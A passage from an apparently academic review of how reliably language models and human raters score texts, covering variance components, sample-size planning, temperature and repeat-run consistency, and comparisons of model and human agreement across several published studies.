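error variance = *V*(system, text)/*n* + *V*(system, rater)/*k* + remaining variance/(*n* × *k*)

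*V*(system, text) arises because systems do relatively well on different questions, and *V*(system, rater) arises because raters favour different systems. The *V*(system, rater) term does not contain *n*, the number of texts, so scoring more texts does not reduce this error. With one rater, *V*(system, rater) therefore sets an upper limit on reliability.

The ceiling depends on the pool of raters and the scoring method. For questions from MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot questions, Anand estimates it at 0.60 for a pool of nine models, which included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and at 0.80 for the six current models alone. When the raters chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each from 0 to 5, the ceiling rose to 0.986. The scoring method therefore accounts for part of the disagreement between raters about which systems are best, and a study of absolute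 scores can't show how the same raters would do on direct comparisons.

### Texts by the same author or on the same question

The bootstrap also assumes that the texts are independent, but each Thai candidate wrote three of the fifteen answers. Answers by one candidate may share a writing style or a misunderstanding that makes them easy or hard to mark consistently. If the relevant errors on answers by the same candidate correlated at 0.5, the fifteen answers would estimate an average about as precisely as 15/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 7.5 independent answers.

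The usual remedy for related observations is to resample whole groups. *LeMat-Synth* (2025), which evaluates models that judge descriptions of how to make materials, had about 20 scientific papers per judge, and many of the papers describe several materials. It resampled whole papers, keeping all the materials from each paper together. Resampling materials individually gave narrower intervals, but the paper calls their precision overconfident because this method treats related observations as independent.

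Grouping by question matters most in the bar exam. The examiners and the models are almost equally reliable on the first question (0.78 and 0.79) and equally reliable on the first and third questions combined (0.75). Nearly all of the gap comes from the second question, which contains the three disputed answers. The examiners' coefficient on that question is negative, and the models' is 0.68. Any conclusion about whether models agree more than examiners on bar-exam questions in general is therefore based on three questions, one of which shows a large difference.

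With only three questions, bootstrapping whole questions would be too crude. The second question would be missing from 30% of the resamples, and in those the panels would look about equally reliable. A study with one answer to each of fifteen questions, all by different candidates, would need no more marking and would give much more information about the exam.

### How many texts and raters are needed

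Suppose a researcher expects an alpha of 0.80 from three examiners and 0.90 from three models, with a correlation of 0.78 between the panels' summed scores. The study should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The two sources of variance in the test above give an approximate formula:

*n* − 1 = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [4(1 − *r*²) + 4/(*k* − 1)] / (ln *W*)²

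The value 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. *W* is 0.20/0.10, or 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.693, which squared is 0.480. The square bracket is 4 × 0.392 + 4/2, or 3.57. The study therefore needs 7.84 × 3.57/0.480, or about 60 independent texts. If the researcher expects an alpha of 0.85 from the examiners instead of 0.80, the study needs about 170. With only 15 texts and an alpha of 0.90 for the models, the examiners' alpha would have to be about 0.59 or lower for an 80% chance of detection, though the approximation is rough for so few texts. Feldt and Ankenmann's *Determining Sample Size for a Test of the Equality of Alpha Coefficients* gives tables for panels with few raters, covering both shared and separate sets of texts.

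Estimating alpha precisely for a single panel also requires many texts. Luh (2024), in *A General Framework for Planning the Number of Items/Subjects*, considers a case with four raters, an expected alpha of 0.7 and a target width of 0.2 for the 95% interval. An earlier formula gives 99 texts, but in Luh's simulations only 54% of samples of that size produced a narrow enough interval. An 80% chance of reaching the target width requires 123 texts.

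Adding raters does little to reduce the number of texts needed. Luh finds that 11 raters would still need 101 texts. More raters do, however, make it possible to generalise to raters outside the study. In Anand's analysis of MT-Bench with its original scoring instructions, two raters who each scored 30 answers per system were as reliable as one rater who scored 77. In the Thai study, adding examiners would help most. Even with thirty examiners chosen at random, ten of whom marked like A, the 95% interval for the share of strict examiners would run from 17% to 53%.

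## One model scoring the same text repeatedly

The cheapest way to get several scores for each text is to have one model score it repeatedly. Studies that do this often report very high reliability coefficients, but their meaning depends on what could change between runs.

### Why scores change between runs

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. To choose each token, it calculates a probability for every possible option and picks one. The temperature setting raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model at temperature 1 gives a text a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4, two runs match 52% of the time. At temperature 0.2, the probability of a 6 rises to 0.88 and two runs match 79% of the time. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so every run returns a 6. Lowering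 the temperature from 1 to 0 therefore raises agreement between runs from 52% to 100%, although the probabilities the model calculates before the temperature adjustment stay the same.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score essays, found that using temperature 0.7 instead of 0 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeat runs, depending on the model. Temperature hardly affected average severity.

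Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical scores. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on how a provider's servers divide up the work, so which of two nearly equally probable tokens ranks higher can change between runs. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, was perfectly consistent at temperature 0, but GPT-4 was not. The effect is usually small. In *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (2025), repeat runs of GPT-4o at temperature 0 had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.98.

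Scores can also change for reasons that identical requests sent on the same day do not reveal.

| What changes | Do identical requests on one day capture it? |
|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Yes, if the temperature is above 0 |
| Rounding in the calculation | Yes |
| Wording of the instructions | No |
| Order of the answers or criteria | No |
| Version of the model | No |

Severity can change considerably between versions of a model. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that it shifted between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then shifted further in the opposite direction between 4.5 and 4.6. *Validity Arguments* recommends having the model rescore a fixed set of responses in every scoring period, as testing programmes already do with human raters. Without this check, an exam board could mistake a change in the model's scoring for a change in students' performance.

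### Why repeat runs push Cronbach's alpha towards 1

If *k* runs return identical scores with variance *V*, the variances of the runs add up to *kV* and the variance of the summed scores is *k*²*V*. Alpha is then *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − 1/*k*), which equals 1 whatever the scores are. Three copies of Examiner A's column from the Thai bar exam would have an alpha of 1, compared with 0.73 for the three real examiners, even though A differs most from the others.

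Runs whose scores differ slightly still correlate almost perfectly. In the earlier essay example, the true scores have a variance of 4 and a single rater's errors have a variance of 1. Suppose a model has the same error variance, of which 0.9 comes from misjudgements of particular essays that recur in every run and 0.1 from errors that change between runs. Two runs then correlate at (4 + 0.9)/5, or 0.98.

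| Score used | Cronbach's alpha | Share of its variance that comes from the true scores |
|---|---|---|
| One run of one model | – | 0.80 |
| Average of five runs of one model | 0.996 | 0.81 |
| Average of five models with unrelated errors | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The five runs have the higher alpha, but their average is hardly better than a single run. Averaging reduces only the part of the error that changes between runs, so even a thousand runs would raise the share only to 0.82. Averaging five marks from one examiner on the same script has the same limit. *Intra-rater reliability* is one person's consistency with their own earlier scores, the human counterpart of agreement between repeat runs.

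Repeat runs can also inflate the alpha of a panel of different models. Two models whose scores correlate at 0.50 have a standardised alpha of 0.67. If each model returns identical scores in five runs and the analyst treats the ten columns as ten raters, alpha rises to 0.96. Averaging each model's runs before calculating alpha across models avoids this.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) had a model grade every participant's response ten times. Pairwise correlations between the runs ranged from 0.981 to 0.986, which gives a standardised alpha of about 0.998. Yet for 17% of the responses, the highest and lowest grades were at least 1.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The study uses the average of the ten runs, which reduces the effect of these differences. The alpha describes the reliability of that average, so someone who ran the model only once could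 not rely on it.

The same caution applies to *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored strategies for a spaceflight competition five times. The ICC for absolute agreement was 0.748 for one run and 0.937 for the average of five, which is the increase the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

### ChatGPT compared with crowd workers

In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) made an early claim that a language model labels texts more consistently than people do. They used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about online content moderation. Trained political science students, crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) followed the same instructions to label the texts for relevance, topic, stance and framing. The researchers measured "intercoder agreement" as the percentage of texts that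 received the same label twice.

| Group | Average agreement | Source of the two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 56% | Two different people |
| Trained annotators | 79% | Two different people |
| ChatGPT, temperature 1 | 91% | Two runs of one model |
| ChatGPT, temperature 0.2 | 97% | Two runs of one model |

This comparison is uneven because only the human figures include differences between raters. Gilardi and colleagues state how they computed the figure, but the term "intercoder agreement" makes the difference easy to miss. The gap between 91% and 97% comes entirely from changing a setting. *Open-source LLMs for text annotation* later reported almost the same increase for GPT-3.5, from 91.7% to 97.6%.

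The percentages are not corrected for chance either. If 90% of tweets belong in one category, two raters who assign labels at random in that proportion will match 82% of the time.

The paper's other main result does not have this problem. ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, measured against the trained annotators' labels. The evidence that ChatGPT was a better annotator than the crowd workers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it was more consistent than people.

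Researchers still use the term "intercoder agreement" for repeat runs of one model. *The Multidimensional Nature of Semantic Transparency in a Cross‐Linguistic Perspective*, a study of how clearly the parts of Chinese compound words convey their meaning, reports it separately for each model and temperature. Across three kinds of rating, DeepSeek-V3's Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.16 and 0.36 at temperature 1 and between 0.69 and 0.79 at temperature 0.2. Qwen-plus was already fairly consistent at temperature 1, and its alpha rose much less.

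### When runs disagree

Repeat runs are not always consistent. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each with identical prompts at temperature 0.6. In the SummaC benchmark, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source article. In MT-Bench, they chose the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between runs for both tasks. It also gives accuracy for SummaC, measured against human labels and averaged over the two categories.

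| Model | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, no random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

On MT-Bench, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. Agreement between different people judging these conversations, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.48. Llama's verdicts were therefore less consistent across runs than people's verdicts were with one another, and Qwen3's were only slightly more consistent.

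Consistency also depended on the criterion. When rating summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 were highly consistent on coherence and factual consistency but very inconsistent on fluency. Worked examples in the prompt and instructions to reason step by step did not improve consistency on SummaC.

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off random sampling harms accuracy. Their evidence is weak, because accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the standard deviation between single runs. The gain from a majority vote, 1.2 to 2.5 points, is more convincing.

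*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) measured consistency between runs with omega, an alternative to Cronbach's alpha. Three small open-weight models chose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times per question, with the answers always in the same order. Omega was between 0.42 and 0.80 at temperatures from 0.25 to 1, and exactly 1 at temperature 0. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call the last result "fixed randomness". A model that gives a 6 a probability of 0.6 and a 7 a probability of 0.4, for example, will choose the 6 every time at temperature 0, so it looks completely certain.

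This warning is sound, but the values above temperature 0 are hard to interpret. Omega is a coefficient for numerical scores, and five answers lettered A to E in random order do not form a scale. Omega also describes the total of all 100 runs. The highest value was 0.80, from Google's Gemma at temperature 0.25. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, that would imply a correlation of only 0.04 between two runs, which is implausibly low for a model at that temperature.

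In a simpler test, the same models were given the correct answers and marked factual answers right or wrong. Omega was about 0.99, but the share of answers marked correct, roughly 4%, varied by up to one percentage point between runs. If this omega also applies to the combined score from 100 runs, two single runs would correlate at only about 0.50.

### Changing the prompt and settings

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measures a model's inconsistency across prompt wordings separately from its measurement error, so that neither is mistaken for the other.

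*How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts of 21 German medical students interviewing four fictional patients. Two people with medical expertise rated each conversation on eight items, from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini did the same, at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7, with and without an instruction to act as an expert. Each of these eight configurations scored the students twice.

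| Comparison | ICC, absolute agreement |
|---|---|
| Same configuration, two runs | About 0.76 to 0.87, with one lower |
| Different configurations of GPT-4o | 0.77 to 0.91 |
| Different configurations of GPT-4o mini | 0.60 to 0.81 |
| GPT-4o and people | 0.41 to 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini and people | Below 0.20 |
| The two people | 0.45 |

Different configurations of GPT-4o agreed with each other about as well as two runs of the same configuration did, so changing the temperature and prompt style added little variation. Internal agreement can be misleading, however. If the ICCs among the four configurations of GPT-4o mini averaged 0.70, a panel of the four would have a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.90 while hardly agreeing with human raters. GPT-4o mini also scored more leniently with the expert instruction and the higher temperature. Its average score rose from 3.5 to almost 3.9, compared with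 a human average of 3.2.

The figures are imprecise because the study included only 21 students. If the ICC between the two people is treated as a correlation, Fisher's *z* gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.74. The study therefore cannot show whether GPT-4o agreed with people better than they agreed with each other.

### Results for recent models

More recent models have usually been very consistent between runs. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested three models on psychology assignments from three British universities, marked from 0 to 100. Each model scored 165 assignments five times at temperature 0. In a separate test on 153 assignments, they tried 27 prompts that varied the detail of the marking criteria, the information about typical grades and the scoring strategy. The last column gives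 the lowest and highest root-mean-square difference from the human marks across those prompts.

| Model | ICC between runs | Same degree class in all five runs | Error across 27 prompts, in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.998 | 98.2% | 10.5 to 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.999 | 99.4% | 8.6 to 11.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.968 | 86.7% | 8.8 to 9.5 |

Gemini was the most consistent model between runs, but its error depended most on the prompt, while GPT was the least consistent and its error depended least on the prompt. An ICC of 0.999 is therefore very weak evidence of how a model would mark if a university reworded its instructions. The last column is only an indirect measure of prompt sensitivity, because two prompts can produce equally large errors on different assignments. GPT's marks may have changed more between prompts than its narrow range suggests.

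Consistency can be high even when the temperature is not 0. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) tested three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash at temperature 1. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of how often several labels match, was between 0.886 and 0.969 across runs. Combining up to seven runs did not significantly improve accuracy. But in *Rating Roulette*, a majority vote helped, probably because those models' runs disagreed more and left more random error to remove. *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026) reports that taking the median of several runs barely improved the scoring of music-analysis answers when the first run was already stable, and that it cannot correct a bias that recurs in every run.

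AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, had Claude Opus 4.6 grade 15 handwritten exams in Arabic and English twice, a week apart. The ICC was 0.96, with an interval of about 0.88 to 0.99 by Fisher's *z*. With a week between runs, differences in scores could come from an update to the model or the grading software as well as from random variation, and a test like this cannot separate the two.

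High consistency between runs cannot make up for disagreement between raters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) had two models rate answers for signs of harmful behaviour, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.627, just below a conventional threshold of 0.667. As partial reassurance, the paper reports that one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an ICC of 0.977 across three runs at temperature 0. This rules out random variation in Haiku's scores as an important cause of the disagreement, but it does not show which model was right.

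Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, gives a more extreme example with two older, small models that each scored 300 answers three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Yet the correlation with the average score from nine people was only 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen.

In *Educational justice. Reliability and consistency of large language models* (2025), six models scored student essays five times each, and their reasons for the scores were less consistent than the scores themselves. This matters if students receive the reasons as feedback.

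### How consistent people are with themselves

Fairly comparing a model's repeat runs with human raters requires people who score the same texts twice, but researchers seldom collect such data. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that intra-rater reliability is a standard measure in essay grading and clinical diagnosis but is completely missing from the human ratings in existing benchmarks for generated text. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement between two people comes from different standards and how much from each person's own inconsistency.

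*LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) comes closest to a fair test. One person and GPT-4o each sorted the same news articles into topics twice, with the same instructions and without seeing their earlier labels. GPT-4o was more consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.93, compared with about 0.80 for the person. Because the study tested only one person, the result may not apply to annotators in general.

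People can be fairly consistent even when the presentation changes. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of answers, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two answers in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. This was a harder test than most repeat runs of models, which keep the order fixed. But the average change would also be small if most pairs had received similar ratings, so it can't be treated as a reliability coefficient.

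A person who rescores a text immediately may remember the first score, so researchers have to wait, and the person's standards can shift in the meantime. A model has no memory of an earlier separate request, so its runs can be seconds apart. This difference in delay makes it harder to compare people with models.

In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments, gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story, and repeated the task months later. The reader put the boundaries in much the same places both times but labelled the segments differently in all three myths. The second sequence of labels was similar to the first but began one step earlier or later, whereas repeat runs of three families of language models began the sequence in the same place. A single coefficient for the labels would have shown the reader's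 inconsistency but not the similarity between the two sequences.

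## Agreement among different models compared with agreement among people

*M-GATE* includes one of the most direct comparisons between a panel of different models and a panel of people. In this benchmark, a language model translates an English sentence into another language and then back into English. Raters score how much of the meaning survived, from 1 (substantially none) to 5 (all of the key meaning).

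Three professional linguists and three small commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) scored the same 300 round-trip translations through 12 languages. The linguists were native English speakers with more than ten years' experience. Every rater saw the original sentence, the English back-translation, a note on the meaning that had to be preserved and, for some sentences, worked scoring examples. No rater saw the intermediate translation, so the task required only comparing two English texts.

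| Pearson correlation | Lowest pair | Mean | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Two people | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| A person and a model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

If each mean were a single correlation from 300 independent texts, Fisher's *z* would give a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.86 for the models and 0.65 to 0.76 for the people. The true intervals may be wider, because the benchmark has only 100 source sentences, so many of the round trips share a source sentence.

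Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82 for the models and 0.69 for the people. Two models gave identical scores 59% of the time and two people 51% of the time, a fairly small difference. The difference was larger for disagreements of at least two points, which occurred between two people on 21% of the texts and between two models on 8%.

The researchers' choice of texts may have favoured the models. They drew equal numbers from four bands of the models' average score, which spread the models' scores across the whole scale. On the full benchmark, where most translations score near the top, the models' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. The people did not score the full benchmark, but a narrower range of quality would normally lower their agreement too. Even if their alpha had stayed at 0.69, it would still have been lower than the models'.

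Within the bands, the same selection lowers agreement among the models. Among texts that the models scored between 3 and 4 on average, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47 for the people and −0.26 for the models, and it was also higher for the people in two of the other three bands. *M-GATE* rightly attributes this to restricted range, which affects the models more because their own scores define the bands.

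Haiku's scores correlated with those of the three people at 0.70 on average, about as well as the people's scores correlated with one another. Gemini and GPT had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.86, but the lowest average correlations with the people, 0.65 and 0.62 respectively. The average scores of the human and model panels correlated at 0.78, with an interval of 0.72 to 0.82. Random error in both panels lowers this correlation somewhat.

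### The same raters on six kinds of task

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 texts, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to the much smaller Mistral 7B. Every rater scored every text on three scales (0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100) and could give fractional scores. The students used the scales in separate sessions, about a week or more apart.

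The published coefficients appear to be ICC(A,*k*), the reliability of a whole panel's average rating. The separate figures for the six women and the six men support this reading, since they are lower than the figure for all twelve by about as much as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Comparing panel averages favours the people, because their panel was twice as large. The last two columns below give the reliability of one rater on the 0 to 5 scale, estimated with the same formula.

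| Benchmark and what raters judged | Average of 12 people | Average of 6 models | One person | One model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B, similarity of two sentences | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| ToxiGen, toxicity of a text | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| MoralChoice, answers to moral dilemmas | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| TruthfulQA, truth of an answer | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| MT-Bench, quality of chatbot answers | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
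| SummEval, quality of summaries | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| All 150 texts | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

For panel averages, agreement is higher among people than among models on four benchmarks, but for individual raters it is higher among people on only two, chatbot answers and summaries. The same pattern holds on the other two scales.

The estimates are imprecise because each benchmark has only 25 texts. For summaries, Feldt's formula gives intervals of about 0.05 to 0.38 for one model and 0.38 to 0.69 for one person. For chatbot answers, the intervals are about 0.08 to 0.43 for one model and 0.29 to 0.61 for one person, so the advantage of people over models is less certain there. These intervals are only a rough guide because the formula ignores severity.

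The pooled figure of 0.74 for one model hides how poorly the models agreed on these two tasks. Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion". The tasks on which the models agreed well dominate the pooled result, and mixing six kinds of text can also widen the range of scores.

The choice of scale had a smaller effect than the choice of task.

| Scale | One person | One model | Average of the people with average of the models |
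|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0 to 5 scale brings models and people closest together. It did so on four of the six benchmarks, but 0 to 10 was best for chatbot answers and 0 to 100 for sentence similarity. The weaker result for 0 to 10 than for both a shorter and a longer scale is also hard to explain, since raters could use fractions on all three. Most of the drop in people's agreement on the 0 to 10 scale came from the men, whose panel coefficient fell from 0.90 to 0.84, while the women's stayed at 0.93. A few raters who used that scale differently could have produced the result.

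### Chinese essays and the sources of disagreement

In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, two human raters for the AP Chinese exam agreed with each other more closely than seven models did. They all scored the 120 stories and emails by students of Mandarin that Jiao and colleagues also analysed. The models, all now superseded, included ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

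Generalizability theory extends classical test theory by dividing the error by source. Each source has a *variance component*, which estimates how much it contributes to the variance of a single score. The table gives the components for the holistic scores, in squared points. It omits differences in difficulty between tasks, which affect all students equally.

| Source of variance | People, stories | Models, stories | People, emails | Models, emails |
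|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students differ in general ability | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Students do better on one task than another | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.297 | 0.433 |
| Raters differ in severity | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Raters' severity changes with the task | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.004 | 0.188 |
| Raters favour different students | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Remainder, specific to a rater and a piece | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |

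The variance components can be used to calculate the expected correlation between two raters' scores on a single task. Variance from students' ability and from how they did on that task reflects real differences between the pieces. Variance from raters favouring different students, along with the remaining variance, reflects disagreement about the order of the pieces. For two people scoring stories, the expected correlation is therefore (0.286 + 0.093)/(0.286 + 0.093 + 0.059 + 0.068), or 0.75, compared with 0.54 for two models. For emails, it is 0.85 for two people and 0.65 for two models.

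The models' correlations are lower almost entirely because their remainder is more than four times as large as the people's. The models disagreed about individual pieces, rather than simply splitting into groups that favoured different students. The analysis cannot separate these disagreements from random variation in a model's scores.

According to the study, the models differed less in average severity than the people did. But the models' severity also changed from task to task, so they were no more alike than the people were when scoring any one task. The two severity components add up to 0.106 for the models and 0.091 for the people on stories, and to 0.188 for the models and 0.100 for the people on emails.

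The variance components also cast doubt on the study's suggestion that emails are harder for models to score because they require a feel for real-life context. The models' scores did generalise less well for emails than for stories, but the models disagreed about the order of the pieces almost equally for both, with variances of 0.417 for emails and 0.405 for stories. The larger difference is that students' results varied more from one email task to the other, which was also true of the people's scores.

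If each student wrote two stories and two emails and two raters scored them all, the reliability of each student's average score would be 0.81 with human raters and 0.71 with models. One person and two models would give more reliable scores than three models.

These estimates come from 30 students and two human raters. A correlation of 0.75 between two raters on one task would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.87 (by Fisher's *z*), which just includes the models' 0.54. Averaging over two tasks makes the estimate more precise, but another pair of exam raters might agree more or less than this pair did.

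### Italian essays and German creativity ratings

Agreement between models was much lower in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025). Five models each scored 67 Italian essays from a master's course in psychology three times, and the researchers averaged the runs. The essays were about 2,500 to 3,000 words long and were scored on four criteria that add up to 30 points.

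The ten Spearman correlations between models ranged from −0.05 to 0.49, with a mean of 0.20. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlations with the other four models were between −0.05 and 0.15. The highest correlation, between DeepSeek and Mistral, has an approximate confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.65 by Fisher's *z*, so at least some of the models partly agreed.

The narrow range of the models' scores helps to explain the weak correlations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averages all lay between 28 and 30, and no model's totals had a standard deviation above 0.80 points, compared with 2.17 for the human scores. So does each model's inconsistency between runs. Gaggioli and colleagues measured this consistency with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages about one third for three random ones. For the total scores it was between 0.13 and 0.42. Tied scores can lower *W*, but much of the disagreement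 between models may still have been random variation within each model.

Two experts assessed each essay, but nobody recorded which expert gave which score. Gaggioli and colleagues therefore could not calculate agreement between the experts, so the study cannot show whether people would have agreed better than the models.

The German creativity study does allow a comparison with people. Saretzki and colleagues tested CLAUS, OCSAI and GPT-4 on responses in German and in English translation. Testing three automated raters in two languages on the five datasets with at least three human raters gives 30 cases. The automated rater had the weakest correlation with the overall total in 15 cases (50%), the strongest in two (6.7%) and neither in 13. In a panel of three people and one automated rater, an automated rater no different from the people would have the weakest correlation in about a quarter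 of cases and the strongest in about another quarter.

CLAUS, which is built on an older and smaller type of language model, accounts for eight of the 15 cases. Translation also seems to have hurt, since nine of the 15 involved translated responses. The average gap was small, however. Correlations with the total averaged 0.71 for the automated raters and 0.74 for the human raters.

The automated raters' agreement with one another was also closer to people's than the 50% suggests. On the German responses, correlations between pairs of automated raters were 0.48, 0.57 and 0.73. The ICC for the average of three people ranged from 0.786 in one study (interval 0.779 to 0.793) to 0.902 in another (0.890 to 0.913), which corresponds to 0.55 to 0.75 for one person. The comparison is approximate because the automated raters' correlations combine all eight studies, while each ICC covers only one.

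### What could explain the different results

The studies differ in several ways. The table compares those that report agreement both among models and among people. In the study of the Thai bar exam, for example, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for the models and 0.36 for the examiners.

| Texts | More consistent, rater for rater | People | Models | Guidance for raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip translations | Models | Professional linguists | Small, recent | Intended meaning of most texts |
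| Thai bar exam | Models | Examiners without a trial round | Large, recent | Eight tiers and an official answer |
| Similarity, toxicity, moral answers, truth | Models | Graduate students | Mixed sizes, mostly older | General criteria |
| Chatbot answers, summaries | People | The same students | The same models | General criteria |
| Chinese stories and emails | People | AP exam raters | Older | Exam guidelines and sample answers |
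| German creativity | Depends on the model | Trained raters | Older, two trained on human ratings | Definition of creativity |

The most direct evidence is for the objectivity of the task, because Li and colleagues varied the task while keeping the raters the same. The reliability of a single model fell from 0.84 on sentence similarity to 0.18 on summaries, while that of a single person fell from 0.79 to 0.53. But the tasks also differ in other ways, such as text length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of objectivity.

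In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers 14 replicated text-annotation studies with 100 texts from each, models agreed less with people on the tasks where people agreed less with each other. In the seven tasks on which people agreed more, their Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.61, and agreement between people and all but one of the models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, people's agreement averaged 0.28, and agreement between people and the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The human figures probably exaggerate the difference between the two groups of tasks a little, because the researchers used those figures to divide the tasks.

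This relation may not extend to agreement among models. In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score 160 conference abstracts from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Fourteen human reviewers split the same abstracts, with two reviewers assigned to each.

| Criterion | ICC(A,*k*), three models | ICC, each model with the reviewers |
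|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.87 | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| Clarity | 0.65 | 0.47 to 0.54 |
| Research question | 0.59 | 0.31 to 0.51 |
| Impact | 0.76 | 0.04 to 0.31 |
| Engagement | 0.74 | 0.29 to 0.38 |
| Applicability | 0.69 | 0.06 to 0.31 |

The models agreed with one another more on impact, engagement and applicability than on clarity or the research question, although Liu and colleagues class the first three as subjective. The models' agreement with the reviewers was weakest on those three. Models can therefore agree with one another on a subjective criterion without agreeing with people. The study does not include an ICC for the reviewers alone, so its ICCs cannot show whether the models or the reviewers were more consistent.

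The evidence on the range of text quality is partial. The average scores of Li and colleagues' two panels differed by 8.5% of the scale on MT-Bench and 10.2% on sentence similarity. Yet the ICC between the panels was 0.52 for MT-Bench and 0.91 for sentence similarity, which suggests that the chatbot answers were too alike in quality for a high coefficient. A narrow range of quality could lower agreement among both the models and the people, but it does not by itself explain why the models agreed less than the people on the same answers.

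*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) grouped answers to physics exam questions by quality. Among four human raters, the ICC was 0.92 for seven clearly strong or weak cases but 0.28 for three middling ones. Adding GPT-4o as a fifth rater raised these figures to 0.94 and 0.30. The study attributes the low ICC for middling cases to the difficulty of scoring partial understanding. But three cases of similar quality would produce a low ICC even if the raters made no larger errors than usual, and three cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

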